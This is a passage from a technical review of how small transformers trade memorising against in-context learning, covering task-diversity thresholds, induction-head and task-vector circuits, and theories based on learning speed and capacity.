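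Gibson and colleagues separate two thresholds. Above about 94 chains, the network generalises from bigrams at some point in training. The change is sharp. Near this value, some runs formed an induction head early, while others had not formed one after 50,000 steps. Above the second threshold, at about 7,000 chains, the network should never go back to memorising. They inferred this threshold by measuring how long generalisation lasted with fewer chains and extrapolating to the number at which it would last indefinitely. Another estimate, based on the share of chains that networks memorised, gave about 5,000. They attribute the lower threshold to a race between circuits and the upper one to limited capacity.

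The same experiment therefore has at least two thresholds for the number of tasks a model needs to generalise. The regression threshold of 16,384 to 32,768 tasks is closer in meaning to the upper one, since it marks where more training on the same tasks stops favouring memorising. These numbers are specific to particular networks and tasks.

### New tasks from outside the training region

The new tasks in these experiments come from the same distribution as the training tasks, so they lie scattered among them. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, left a whole region of tasks out of training. Each task was a regression vector of length 1 in ten dimensions, so the possible tasks form the surface of a sphere, and each context had 50 examples. They trained ten-layer transformers on vectors from a cap of this sphere, meaning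 all vectors within some angle of a fixed direction, and tested them on bands at every angle up to the opposite pole.

Networks trained on caps of less than about 120° did well inside the cap and worse outside it. From about 120°, they did about equally well everywhere. With noise of variance 0.25 in the answers, this change happened at about 135°. The best predictor for the training cap cannot generalise in this way because it averages over vectors in the cap. Any average of vectors within 120° of the cap's axis has a component of at least −0.5 along that axis, whereas the vector at the opposite pole has a component of −1.

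The share of the sphere's surface that the cap covers doesn't seem to determine when the change happens. The change came near 120° in both three and ten dimensions. In three dimensions, a 120° cap covers only 75 per cent of the surface. In ten, most of the surface lies near the equator, so the same cap covers about 94 per cent and leaves little to extrapolate to. Networks with two, three and ten layers also changed at about the same angle.

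Specialising helped the networks inside caps of up to about 90°, where they beat least squares when they had only a few examples because they could use what they had learned about the cap. Above 120°, the networks performed much like least squares, but their error did not fall to zero after ten noiseless examples, whereas the error of least squares does.

Goddard and colleagues also varied the number of tasks, from 4 to 2,048. Networks trained on too few tasks failed on new ones even within the cap. Networks trained on many tasks from a small cap handled new tasks inside it but not outside. Only networks trained on many tasks from a wide cap did well everywhere. The number of tasks and their spread are therefore separate requirements, and K measures only the number.

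All these tasks were linear functions. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, tested a GPT-2 model on kinds of function absent from its training and found that it struggled. It tended to answer as if it had fitted the new examples with whichever familiar kind of function gave the lowest error. Goddard and colleagues cite failures under other changes, including test vectors at right angles to all the training vectors. A network can therefore extend a method to new parameter values without being able to learn a new kind of rule.

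### What matching outputs leave open

A network's match with the memorising or the generalising predictor is informative only on sequences where the two predictors give different answers. Gibson and colleagues note that with many chains, the unigram memoriser and the unigram generaliser both guess almost evenly among the states, so a network early in training can resemble both. Raventós and colleagues looked for disagreement between the two predictors on tasks midway between pairs of training tasks. With 32 training tasks, the network's error at the midpoints matched the memorising predictor's. With 1,024, it was lower but still above ridge regression's, and with 32,768 it matched ridge regression's. But agreement on one range of inputs need not extend to another, as Garg and colleagues found when they scaled up the inputs.

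Matching a network's outputs does not identify the computation that produced them. Park and colleagues' weighted average describes a network's predictions, but its four terms need not correspond to four separate parts of the network. Wurgaft and colleagues can predict a transformer's outputs throughout training without looking at its weights, so their success is compatible with any mechanism that produces those outputs.

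Gibson and colleagues' full transformer normally generalises from bigrams with an induction head. They forced its second attention layer to spread its attention evenly, so that an induction head could not form. With embeddings of about 100 dimensions, enough to hold all 10 × 10 transition probabilities, the network still went through the same four phases, including bigram generalising, using a task vector instead.

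## Circuits found inside the toy models

Gibson and colleagues' transformer could generalise from bigrams with or without an induction head, so its outputs alone do not show how it computes them. Researchers have to measure or alter the signals inside a network to identify a circuit, the connected parts that produce a behaviour.

### Measuring, ablating, patching and clamping

The simplest method is to record where each attention head attends. Gibson and colleagues use three such measures. The previous-token score is the average weight a head gives to the token just before the current one. It is about 1/N if the head spreads its attention evenly over N positions, and 1 if it attends only to the previous token. The induction score is the total weight on positions that directly follow an earlier copy of the current token. With ten equally common states, even attention would score about 0.1.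 The third is the effective number of positions, exp(−Σⱼ aⱼ log aⱼ), which equals 4 for a head that divides its attention equally among four positions. All three measures are correlational, because a head can attend to the right place without affecting the answer if later parts of the network don't use the information it moves.

Ablation tests whether removing a signal changes the output. Gibson and colleagues replace the vector passed along one connection with its average over a batch of 512 sequences. This keeps what the sequences have in common and removes what is specific to each. If the predictions hardly change, the network was not using that connection to distinguish between sequences.

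Patching replaces the signal passing along a connection with the corresponding signal from a different input. If the output changes to match the second input, the signal carried the information that distinguishes the two inputs. Ablation can show that a connection matters, while patching can also show what information passes along it.

Both methods give causal evidence about a network with fixed weights. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) studies how a circuit develops by "clamping" some internal signals, which means holding them at ideal values throughout training while the rest of the network learns as usual. If the remaining parts then develop much sooner, the clamped parts had been delaying them.

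### An induction head traced connection by connection

Gibson and colleagues analysed a network with two layers, each with one attention head and an MLP, and an embedding dimension of D = 64. They identified 23 connections between its parts and ablated them one at a time. The connections with the largest effects formed a provisional circuit. The researchers then ablated all the connections outside this circuit at once, and added or removed single connections to check that the circuit was sufficient and that each part was necessary. They repeated this for each of the four phases described by Park and colleagues, using a network trained on K = 1,024 Markov chains for the generalising phases and one trained on 32 for the memorising phases.

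The unigram generaliser needs only the first layer. That layer's attention head averages the tokens in the context, and its MLP turns the average into a prediction. The current token contributes almost nothing. The unigram memoriser starts from the same average but uses both MLPs. It also uses the current token to find the right row in a stored table of transition probabilities.

The bigram generaliser is a statistical induction head. Ablation showed, as the attention measures could not, that the first MLP acts between the two attention heads. It combines each token with its predecessor in a new vector, and the second head takes its queries, keys and values from these vectors. The second MLP then converts the result into probabilities. In the usual description of an induction head, the second head instead compares the current token directly with the record that the first head left at each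 position.

Gibson and colleagues regard the two arrangements as equivalent in function. The reduced models without MLPs, including their own model of the unigram plateau, therefore describe the right computation but omit some of the parts that carry it out.

### Induction heads that smooth their counts

An induction head exactly reproduces the bigram frequencies of the context only if all of its second layer's attention goes to matches. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) works out what the head computes when some attention goes to other positions.

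Take the sequence A B A B A A B A again. Four of its tokens follow an A, and three of those are B. Three more tokens follow a B, and all of them are A. If the head gives each match w times as much attention as each non-match, the probability of B as the next token is

P(B) = 3w / (4w + 3).

When w = 1, this is 3/7, close to the unigram frequency of B. When w is very large, it approaches the bigram frequency, 3/4. A weight of 6 gives 2/3, which is the best estimate under the smoothed formula that Edelman and colleagues used. Imperfect attention can therefore improve a prediction, and a moderate induction score does not necessarily mean that the circuit is unfinished.

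Smoothing matters more when the next token depends on several previous tokens, since exact matches are then rare. For this case, D'Angelo and colleagues construct a circuit with one first-layer head for each previous token that matters. A single second-layer head weights each earlier position by e^(βr), where r is the number of matching tokens and β sets how strongly matches count. (In the full version, each distance has its own β.)

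Suppose the current context ends in A B. One earlier place matches both tokens and was followed by C, three match one token and were followed by A, and ten match neither and were followed by B. Counting only full matches makes C certain. If each matching token instead multiplies a place's weight by 10, the groups' total weights are 100, 30 and 10, so C gets a probability of 0.71, A gets 0.21 and B gets 0.07. Language models built on n-grams, which are runs of n tokens, long used a similar mixture of longer and shorter contexts.

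A second kind of smoothing uses the special token that many models place at the start of every sequence. Because this token is always present, the head can give it a fixed attention weight, which adds the same small amount to the count of every next token. In the first example, let w be very large and let the start token receive twice the weight of a match, divided equally between A and B. The probability of B is then (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 2/3, as in the smoothed formula.

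The construction proves only that suitable weights exist. D'Angelo and colleagues also trained transformers, including standard ones, and found the attention patterns that the construction predicts. Without a start token, the networks relied on partial matches. With a start token, they added constants to the counts and matched the best possible predictor when each context's probabilities were independent. When contexts with the same last token had similar probabilities, the networks combined both methods. The attention patterns are correlational evidence, but the experimenters controlled whether there was a start token, so adding it caused the change of method.

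### The task recognition head

The circuit for bigram memorising also begins with a first-layer head that attends to the previous token. The second head, however, no longer looks for matches and spreads its attention over the whole sequence. Gibson and colleagues call this circuit a task recognition head. It works in three stages:

1. The first head and the first MLP encode each pair of neighbouring tokens as a vector, λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ).
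2. The second head averages these vectors over the context. The result, φ = (1/N) Σᵢ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ), is the task vector.
3. The second MLP combines φ with the current token and produces the stored transition probabilities.

In the earlier example, one chain stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. Each pair of adjacent tokens can be encoded as a single number λ, which is +1 if the tokens are the same and −1 if they differ. Over a long context, the average of λ approaches 0.8 for the first chain and −0.8 for the second. For the short context A A A B B, the average is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5, which points to the first chain. Since the current token is B, the decoder gives another B a probability of about 0.9.

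The encoding has to be nonlinear, so the circuit needs an MLP before the average. If λ were the sum of one vector for the earlier token and another for the later token, its average would depend only on how often each token occurs, which does not distinguish these two chains.

With 128 chains, the ideal bigram memoriser nearly reaches its best performance after about 100 tokens, while the ideal bigram generaliser needs about 10,000 tokens to predict comparably well.

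The main causal evidence comes from patching. Gibson and colleagues ran the network on a sequence from one chain but replaced the second head's output with its output on a sequence from another chain. The network then applied the second chain's transition probabilities to the current token of the original sequence. In the example with two chains, this patch would reduce the probability of another B from about 0.9 to about 0.1. The decoder must therefore get the identity of the chain from the task vector and the current token from elsewhere. Patching the first head's average in the unigram memoriser had a similar effect, so both memorising circuits use a task vector.

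Other evidence is correlational. During training, task vectors gradually clustered by chain, and the estimated information they contained about the chain's identity rose towards the maximum of log₂ K bits for K chains, or 5 bits for 32 chains.

Gibson and colleagues then asked whether the task vectors encode which chain is likely or the bigram frequencies of the context. The two are hard to separate because a vector that encodes either one also carries information about the other. They trained linear decoders, which read a quantity from weighted sums of a vector's components, on the network's task vectors and on two sets of comparison vectors, one optimised to hold bigram frequencies and the other to identify chains. The decoders recovered the chain's identity better from the task vectors than from the bigram-optimised vectors, provided K was small enough for the embedding width. They never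 recovered bigram frequencies better from the task vectors than from the chain-optimised vectors.

The full list of connections is less well supported than the account of the task vector. With 64 or 128 chains, the traced circuit no longer reproduced the networks' predictions well, and adding individual connections helped only a little. Patching the task vector still worked in those networks.

### Generalising with a task vector

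A task vector can also support predictions for new chains, as it did in the transformer whose second layer could not look for matches. If the vector holds estimates of all 100 transition probabilities, the decoder only has to read the row for the current token.

To see when training produces this solution, Gibson and colleagues built a minimal model with no attention. It receives neighbouring pairs directly, averages their encodings and decodes the average together with the current token, so it cannot form an induction head. With very many training chains and a task vector of about 100 dimensions or more, its loss on new chains approached that of the ideal bigram generaliser. With few chains, it memorised them even when the vector was wide enough to hold all 100 probabilities, so generalising this way depended on diverse training data as well as width.

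Finding a task vector therefore doesn't prove that a model has memorised, nor does success on new chains prove that it has an induction head. Once the circuit has the pairs, its only operation across positions is an average, and Gibson and colleagues note that recurrent networks could implement it too. This may be why the LSTM of Xie and colleagues recognised familiar sources so well, although recurrent networks seldom learned to match items in the Omniglot experiments.

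### Redundant heads

Real transformers have several heads per layer, which makes ablation harder to interpret. Singh and colleagues studied a two-layer, attention-only transformer with eight heads in its second layer. Each sequence contained two labelled Omniglot characters, followed by a query that matched one of them. There were 50 characters, with one drawing of each, and five labels, which were reassigned at random for every sequence so that the network had to use the context. At first, the network guessed between the two labels in the context, with 50 per cent accuracy. Its accuracy then rose abruptly to 99.99 per cent. It also handled new characters and pairs of labels that had never occurred together in training.

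Several second-layer heads became induction heads. Their outputs add together, and the remaining heads can make up for the loss of any one, so removing heads one at a time understates what each can do. Removing the strongest head lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, and removing any other hardly changed it. When Singh and colleagues removed every second-layer head but one, the strongest head alone reached 98 per cent accuracy, and some of the others also did well. Three first-layer heads attended to the previous token, and these too were partly interchangeable.

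A part may still have a function even if removing it alone has no effect. Gibson and colleagues' network partly avoids this problem because it has only one head per layer. They also tested what the circuit could do after ablating everything else.

When Singh and colleagues trained the network with only one second-layer head active, it learned to solve the task whichever head they chose, but more slowly than with all eight.

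### Holding parts of the circuit fixed during training

For the clamping experiments, the researchers kept only the head that had become strongest. They fixed some of the induction head's operations to be perfect from the start of training, then tracked how the loss fell as the network learned the rest.

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
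| Attention to the previous token | Copying it forward, matching, copying the label | Much the same |
| The whole first-layer operation | Matching, copying the label | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying the label | First layer, matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| First layer and copying the label | Matching | Close to a smooth decline |
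| First layer and matching | Copying the label | Smooth decline |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the first-layer operation, the matching and the copying of the label interact to produce the sudden drop. Each develops fairly smoothly once the other two are in place. Earlier work had concentrated on the first two and often treated copying as easy.

A toy equation shows how smooth parts can produce a sudden change. Let a, b and c be the strengths of the three parts, and let the loss be ½(1 − abc)². Gradient descent then increases a at the rate bc(1 − abc). If all three strengths start at 0.1, the rate starts at about 0.01, and the loss stays almost flat until the parts have strengthened one another. If b and c are already 1, the rate starts at 0.9 and declines steadily as a approaches 1. If only c is fixed at 1, the rate starts at about 0.1, and the plateau is shorter.

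Reddy's equation for the loss has the same multiplicative structure, but Reddy tested it with a reduced model and by tracking signals during training. Clamping adds causal evidence from a trained transformer that these parts limit one another. However, it creates an artificial situation, since a network would not normally have one perfect part while the others were still untrained.

Clamping also separates the effects of the number of classes and the number of labels. Increasing either one delayed the sudden drop in the full network. With the other parts supplied, more classes slowed the learning of matching but not of label copying, while more labels slowed copying but not matching. In the item–label experiments of Chan and colleagues and of Reddy, more classes favoured in-context learning. If more classes do not make an induction head form faster, and may slow it down, the more likely explanation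 is that they slow memorising more than they slow the formation of the induction head.

### Which of several circuits wins

A transformer with several heads can often implement the same function in more than one way. For example, any of its first-layer heads might become the previous-token head, and a second-layer head could read from any of them. Musat and colleagues analyse the competition between these alternatives in attention-only transformers. Their theory covers a broad class of copying tasks, including recalling an item's partner, following a chain of such pairs, and matching n-grams.

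Musat and colleagues' analysis relies on the tokens being interchangeable. Averaged over the data, the gradient for matching A with A is then the same as the gradient for matching B with B. If those weights start out equal, they stay equal, and one number can describe them all. Other numbers describe how strongly a head matches a token with the partner stored for it in the weights, or a position with the one before it. Musat and colleagues prove that if a network's weights start in this regular form, they keep it throughout training, so a handful of numbers, each with a clear meaning, can replace the full set of weights. They call the resulting space an invariant manifold.

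Several in-context circuits could form in the same transformer, and the initial weights determined which one did. The space of possible initial weights divided into regions with sharp boundaries, one region for each circuit. Near a boundary, a small difference in the initial weights can therefore lead to a different circuit. The statistics of the training data provably influence the outcome of the competition between in-context and in-weights learning.

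The researchers control the starting weights, so this is causal evidence for the simplified networks. Ordinary random weights do not start in the regular form. Musat and colleagues show in experiments, but do not prove, that training moves networks towards it. Their main analysis also omits MLPs, which are essential to both of the bigram circuits that Gibson and colleagues traced.

Singh and colleagues' eight heads partly fit this explanation. The head that learned fastest when trained alone also became the strongest in the full network, as expected if its starting weights gave it an advantage. But the second strongest head was one of the slowest when trained alone. It may have developed early in the full network because the strongest head was already there, so a head's place in the order doesn't depend only on its own starting weights.

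### Separate pathways for items and context

Chen and colleagues proposed that in-context and in-weights learning may also compete for room in the same vectors. They compared the vectors inside networks trained on the Omniglot task using two clustering scores. The first measures how well the query's vector separates different characters, and the second measures how well it separates different labels given to the same character in context. Across three training settings and four points in training, the first score rose with in-weights accuracy and the second with in-context accuracy.

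The scores are correlational evidence, so they do not establish that lack of room causes the conflict. The vectors also came from the last layer, just before the output, where they would be likely to cluster by whatever determines the answer, although other layers gave similar results.

A more direct test gives the two kinds of information separate pathways. In Chen and colleagues' design, one encoder processes each image without access to the context. The network also stores a vector for each label. If a label appears in the context, a second encoder replaces its stored vector with one computed from the context. Other labels keep their stored vectors. Each label's score is the dot product of its vector and the query's.

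With separate pathways alone, in-weights accuracy was 99.6 per cent, but in-context accuracy was only 55 per cent, where chance is 50. The vectors computed from the context had stopped adding anything to the stored ones. Chen and colleagues prevented this by adding random noise to the label scores during training. With the best noise setting, the network reached 91 per cent in context and 89 per cent from its weights. More noise reduced both figures. The improvement therefore depends on the training method as well as the separate pathways, and does not establish that a shared space caused the original conflict.

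The researchers also replaced the drawings with token embeddings from three Llama 3 language models. An ordinary transformer stayed at chance when answering from context and reached 97 to 99 per cent accuracy when answering from its weights. The network with separate pathways reached 65 to 80 per cent from context and 94 to 97 per cent from its weights. The separate-pathway design requires a clear division between the examples and the query, and a single-value answer, so it does not yet apply to open-ended text.

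## Theory: learning speed and capacity as the deciding factors

Chen and colleagues suspect that in-context and in-weights learning compete for capacity in the same vectors. Limited capacity could also explain the task-diversity threshold, the number of training tasks K above which a network generalises. A network of fixed size can store only so many tasks, and beyond that number a method that uses the context gives a lower training loss than an incomplete memory. Alternatively, the network may have enough capacity, but storing more tasks takes longer, so the in-context solution forms first. Once the network answers from the context, little loss is left to drive memorising.

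If capacity sets the threshold, larger networks should have higher thresholds, and making one part of a network learn more slowly should not move the threshold. If learning speed sets it, slowing one part should move the threshold even though the network can still represent the same solutions. Random differences in the starting weights should also affect the outcome near the threshold.

### A model with capacity limits and no race

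Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, solved a case in which nothing can depend on speed. The task is linear regression with K weight vectors in D dimensions, as in the experiments of Raventós and colleagues. Linear attention leaves out the exponential that normally turns scores into attention weights. After some simplification, and apart from one minor term, the model's prediction is

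ŷ = x_query · Γ · (1/N) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ.

The sum is a rough estimate of the weight vector w, because y tends to be large when x points the same way as w. The model only has to learn the D × D matrix Γ, which corrects this estimate. Lu and colleagues calculate the best Γ for the training data directly, so their model has no training period in which one solution could overtake another.

They then compare the error on new tasks with the error on training tasks. With long contexts and many training sequences, the gap is proportional to 1 − K/D when K is below D, and zero when K is above D. Fewer than D weight vectors leave some directions unused. Γ can reduce the error on training tasks by ignoring those directions, but ignoring them causes errors on new tasks.

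This sharp transition shows what a lack of capacity can do, but the model is an extreme case. Cagnetta and Christensen (*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, 2026) point out that a linear model cannot fit the memorising predictor exactly, however few tasks there are. A transformer can come close. In eight dimensions, Raventós and colleagues' main network had a threshold of more than 16,000 tasks, rather than the linear model's eight, although their threshold also roughly doubled when the number of dimensions doubled. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) adds training time to a solvable model. With D = 10, the model's test loss rises during training on 10 tasks but falls steadily during training on 100.

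### A minimal model of memory and attention

Nguyen and Reddy studied how memorisation and in-context learning compete in their one-layer transformer. Each context holds N = 100 labelled items, including a copy of the query, and each of the K training items has a fixed label of +1 or −1. The network memorised the labels when K was well below about 10,000 and learned in context when K was well above that.

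To explain this, Nguyen and Reddy built a smaller model in which two separate parts each produce a logit, a number that can be positive or negative. The two logits add up to z, and the probability of the label +1 is 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

1. The memory vote comes from an MLP that sees only the query. It can store labels but cannot use the context.
2. The attention vote is c · Σⱼ aⱼℓⱼ, where ℓⱼ is the label of item j and the attention weight aⱼ is proportional to exp(m xⱼ·x_query).

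As before, m is the strength of matching and c is the weight given to labels from the context. Different items have dot products close to 0, so the copy of the query receives eᵐ/(eᵐ + N − 1) of the attention. With N = 100, this is 1 per cent at m = 0, 60 per cent at m = 5 and 99.6 per cent at m = 10. The model learns in context when both m and c become large.

Nguyen and Reddy assume that the two votes add and that two strengths are enough to describe the attention layer. They did not derive this model from the transformer, so the support for these assumptions comes from the predictions they lead to.

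Memorising slows the attention part because of how the cross-entropy loss works. The benefit of slightly raising the logit of the right answer equals the probability that the model still gives to the wrong one. If the MLP gives the right label a probability of 0.5, the benefit is 0.5 per unit of logit. At 0.99 it is 0.01, or a fiftieth as much. Let r be the probability that the MLP gives to the wrong label, averaged over the K training items. It starts at about 1/2 and approaches 0 as the MLP memorises them. While c and m are small, the loss is approximately

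loss = (loss of the MLP alone) − (r/N)(c·eᵐ − qc²/2),

where q is a number between 0 and 1 that also depends only on the MLP. Gradient descent then changes the two strengths at the rates

dc/dt = (r/N)(eᵐ − qc) and dm/dt = (r/N)·c·eᵐ.

Both rates contain the factor r/N. A longer context slows learning because the copy of the query at first receives only 1/N of the attention, and memorising slows it by reducing r. At this stage, the attention part changes the loss only by order 1/N, so the MLP memorises almost as fast as it would alone. After the attention part has formed, it slows memorising by multiplying the rate by about e^(−c).

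These equations assume random labels in each context. Exactly balanced labels remove the initial push on c, as in the balanced-label experiment.

### The time to learn in context and the threshold

Suppose c starts at 0 and m at a small value m₀. The term qc is negligible at first, so dividing the second equation by the first gives dm/dc = c, and therefore c² = 2(m − m₀). Substituting this into the second equation gives

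dm/dt = (r/N)·√(2(m − m₀))·eᵐ.

The larger m is, the faster it grows, so it stays small for a long time and then shoots up. Integrating the equation shows that this happens when

2∫r dt = √(2π)·N·e^(−m₀), or about 2.5·N·e^(−m₀).

The left-hand side grows more slowly as the MLP memorises the training items. While the MLP is still guessing, r is 1/2 and the left-hand side equals the ordinary training time. If the training items are new at every step, the MLP can never memorise them, so the slowdown never occurs. The time to acquire in-context learning is then 2.5·N·e^(−m₀), which is proportional to the context length. The theory doesn't convert its units of time into training steps.

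With a fixed set of K items, the outcome depends on whether the clock stops. If the MLP never stores every label, r stays above zero, the clock never stops, and in-context learning always appears eventually. Nguyen and Reddy call such a network capacity-constrained. A Zipf distribution with an exponent of 1 or less can have the same effect, because rare items that the MLP has not stored account for most of the loss. If the MLP can store all the labels, the clock may stop at a finite total. In-context learning then appears only if this total exceeds 2.5·N·e^(−m₀), so the outcome depends on learning speed.

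Suppose, for example, that r decays as ½e^(−t/T), so the clock never passes T. With N = 100 and m₀ = 0, in-context learning starts when the clock reaches 251. This happens at time 394 if T = 400, at 542 if T = 300, and at about 865 if T = 260. If T = 250, it never happens. Only a narrow range of T gives a very late start, so most networks should learn in context fairly early or not at all.

To find out which case applied, Nguyen and Reddy trained the MLP by itself on between 500 and 50,000 items and recorded r. It fell fast enough for the total to be finite, so this MLP was not capacity-constrained. The total grew as K^ν, with ν about 0.7. The threshold K* is the number of items at which this total equals the time that in-context learning needs:

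K* ∝ N^(1/ν)·e^(−m₀/ν).

With ν = 0.7, the exponent 1/ν is 1.43, so doubling the context length should raise the threshold about 2.7 times.

### Tests on the full transformer

Nguyen and Reddy measured the original transformer's threshold at several context lengths and found an exponent of 1.41, close to the predicted 1.43. This strongly supports the theory, because the prediction was based on a measurement of the MLP alone and used none of the transformer's results.

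They also trained about 100 networks at each context length on items that changed at every step. The median time to reach 95 per cent in-context accuracy was proportional to N, as it was for a two-layer transformer. Some networks took far longer than the median, which the theory predicts because the waiting time depends exponentially on m₀. Lowering m₀ by 0.5 makes the wait 65 per cent longer.

The starting weights also decide the outcome near the threshold. At K = 9,666, Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 networks that differed only in their random seeds. Some learned in context relatively early and others still had not after 450,000 steps, with few cases in between. Kirsch and colleagues had seen a similar split in meta-learning experiments. A race between in-context learning and memorisation naturally explains this split, whereas limited capacity gives no obvious reason for networks of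 the same size to differ in this way.

Nguyen and Reddy also tested the assumption that the two votes add. After in-context learning has appeared, the loss on new items should be about e^(−c). When the query's item is absent from the context, attention settles on some other item, whose label is wrong half the time. A wrong label gives a loss of about c, so the average loss should be about c/2. With c = 6, the two losses are about 0.0025 and 3. In the runs where Nguyen and Reddy could track both losses, they stayed close to the predicted curve.

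The theory predicts how the threshold moves but not where it lies, because it leaves a constant factor undetermined. The value of ν was fitted to experiments, no existing theory explains it, and another kind of MLP could have a different one. The derivation also treats different items as exactly orthogonal, which cannot hold for long enough contexts when D is only 63. Wurgaft and colleagues object more generally that the analysis assumes competition between the two solutions, whereas they try to explain where the competition comes from.

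### Too little data for each task

A network may also fail to memorise because it has seen too few examples of each task. Bryan Chan and colleagues build their theory on this possibility. Their model combines two predictors with a gate α:

prediction = α·g + (1 − α)·h.

The in-weights predictor g is a table with a separate entry for every query. The in-context predictor h averages the labels in the context, giving more weight to items that resemble the query. The gate's value lies between 0 and 1 and can differ between sequences. An ideal gate selects the predictor with the lower expected error on new data.

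The table's prediction for a query improves each time that query appears in training. After n appearances, its expected loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most about ((L − 1)/2)·(log n)/n, where L is the number of labels. More data cannot eliminate the in-context predictor's error, because irrelevant labels in the context always receive some weight. For L = 10 and eight context examples, one of them irrelevant, Bryan Chan and colleagues' formula gives a minimum error of about 0.028. The bound on the table's excess loss is about 1.04 after ten appearances, 0.031 after 1,000 and 0.004 after 10,000. The ideal gate therefore uses the context for rare queries and the table for common ones, and switches more queries to the table as data accumulate. If nothing in the context is relevant, the in-context predictor fails and the gate should choose the table.

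The minimum error depends partly on a limit the researchers set on how strongly h can match items. An induction head with sharper attention would have a lower minimum error, and the table would need more data to beat it.

Bryan Chan and colleagues show that a network can use its training loss in place of its error on future data, which is unavailable during training. If each training sequence is new, the loss on it before the weights change is already a fair test. The best gate for an input picks the predictor with the lower total loss on that input so far, and ordinary gradient methods can learn to approximate this choice. The proof leaves out the time needed to learn h, which is central to Nguyen and Reddy's theory. It also gives the gate a separate value for every distinct sequence, whereas a transformer has to choose well in new contexts.

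The theory matched results on a small synthetic task and on a version with Omniglot characters that had 20 common classes, 1,603 rare classes and two examples in each context. The transformer at first used the context for rare classes, then stopped as the training set grew.

Cagnetta and Christensen calculate how much data each solution needs. In their task, which is the same as Wurgaft and colleagues' urn task, every document has one of K topics, and a topic is a list of probabilities for V words. Each word in a document is drawn independently from its topic. The generalising predictor counts the words so far and adds one to each count. Cagnetta and Christensen call the memorising predictor "specialised" because it stores the topics rather than the training documents.

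Storing the topics means estimating K(V − 1) numbers. With S training words, even the best possible learner has an excess loss of about K(V − 1)/(2S), so it needs many more than KV words to specialise. The counting rule belongs to a family of rules with V² parameters, and a learner that estimates them has an excess loss of about V²/(2S). The rule becomes useful when this excess falls below G, the rule's advantage over guessing all words equally. That happens at about S = V²/(2G), whatever the value of K. If K is much larger than V/(2G), a growing training set will therefore support the in-context counting rule before the specialised one.

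With V = 32 and K = 512, for example, KV is 16,384 words, or 128 documents of 128 words each. Doubling the number of topics doubles this figure but doesn't change the requirement for the in-context rule. One-layer transformers followed both predictions, with no fitted parameters. Cagnetta and Christensen tuned the training settings for each case, so these results concern the amount of data, not how quickly a given network learns. They have not proved that their argument about estimating the counting rule applies to a trained transformer.

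Context length has opposite effects in the two theories, so there is no single law for how the threshold depends on N. Longer documents increase G and so lower Cagnetta and Christensen's threshold, because more words give a better estimate of the topic in the topic task. A longer context raises Nguyen and Reddy's threshold, because only one item in the context is useful in the item–label task and it becomes harder to find.

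### The lower threshold in Markov chains

Gibson and colleagues argue that learning speed matters at their lower threshold of about 94 Markov chains, and capacity at the upper one of about 7,000.

Limited capacity probably does not explain the lower threshold. Networks trained on slightly more than 94 chains generalise for a while and then memorise the chains, so they must have had enough capacity to do so.

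Gibson and colleagues explain the race with a mixture of two circuits, a and b. The network gives the next state the probability ϑ·pₐ + (1 − ϑ)·p_b, where pₐ and p_b are the circuits' predictions and ϑ is a learned weight. If circuit a gives the correct state a probability of 0.3 and circuit b gives it 0.1, training increases ϑ. The gradient that improves circuit b contains the factor 1 − ϑ, which is only 0.1 when ϑ = 0.9. The circuit that predicts better early in training can therefore end up dominating, even if the other would eventually have been better. An induction head takes about the same time to form whatever the value of K, whereas memorising takes longer as K grows.

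To test this, Gibson and colleagues changed the speed of each circuit separately. They first slowed the induction head by reducing the gradient on the first layer's previous-token attention to a tenth, which changed the network's learning but not its computations. They trained these networks ten times longer to allow for the slower learning. The threshold roughly doubled. In the other experiment, they sped up memorising by giving the second MLP a learned vector that identified the current chain, which raised the threshold about tenfold.

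In control runs, the first change delayed the induction head without affecting memorising at small K. The second sped up memorising but didn't affect the induction head at large K.

The slowed gradient is the cleaner test because it leaves the set of possible solutions unchanged, so a theory based only on capacity would not predict that it moves the threshold. Under Nguyen and Reddy's law, an induction head that took ten times as long to form would raise the threshold about 27-fold. The size of the shift doesn't test this law, because Gibson and colleagues slowed only one of the parts an induction head needs, and in a different task.

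Supplying the chain's identity makes memorising more accurate as well as faster. A network that memorises from unigram counts has increasing difficulty telling chains apart as K grows. Gibson and colleagues calculate that even the ideal version of this predictor eventually does worse on the training chains than the bigram generaliser. Knowing the chain's identity removes this difficulty, so some of the tenfold increase may come from greater accuracy.

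### The upper threshold and its extrapolations

Nobody has directly observed a network pass the upper threshold, because a network that is still generalising might memorise later. Gibson and colleagues first estimated the threshold by measuring the time from the sudden drop in loss to the point where the training loss fell below that of the ideal bigram generaliser, which requires some memorising. This time grew with K roughly as 1/(K₂ − K)², where K₂ is the upper threshold, and the best fit put K₂ at about 7,000. According to this formula, halving the distance to the threshold makes generalisation last four times as long.

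Gibson and colleagues based their second estimate on how many chains the networks memorised. They counted a chain as memorised if the network beat the bigram generaliser on it by more than 0.001, roughly the size of chance fluctuations in networks trained on unlimited chains. Networks trained on more than about 256 chains memorised only some of them. Gibson and colleagues fitted curves to estimate the final share memorised at each K, then extended the downward trend until it reached zero, at about 5,000 chains. The two estimates roughly agree, but both rely on extrapolation, and the main set of experiments went up to only 1,024 chains.

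Gibson and colleagues' evidence that capacity sets this threshold comes from a minimal model without attention, which has only an encoder and a decoder for the task vector. They looked for the number of chains at which memorising no longer beat the bigram generaliser. Adding a layer to the encoder barely changed this number. Removing one of the decoder's two hidden layers lowered it from between 1,000 and 10,000 to about 100. Widening the task vector raised it steeply, up to a width of about 100. They conclude that the main difficulty is turning a task vector into the right transition probabilities, not recognising the chain.

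This result does not transfer directly to the full transformer. The transformer's decoder, its second MLP, has one hidden layer. The minimal model with a decoder of that depth stopped memorising at about 100 chains, far below the transformer's estimated threshold of 7,000. The runs in the search also lasted 400,000 steps, so a decoder that learned very slowly could look like one that lacked capacity. Gibson and colleagues write only that the upper threshold is "likely" due to limited capacity.

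### How far two thresholds settle the disagreement

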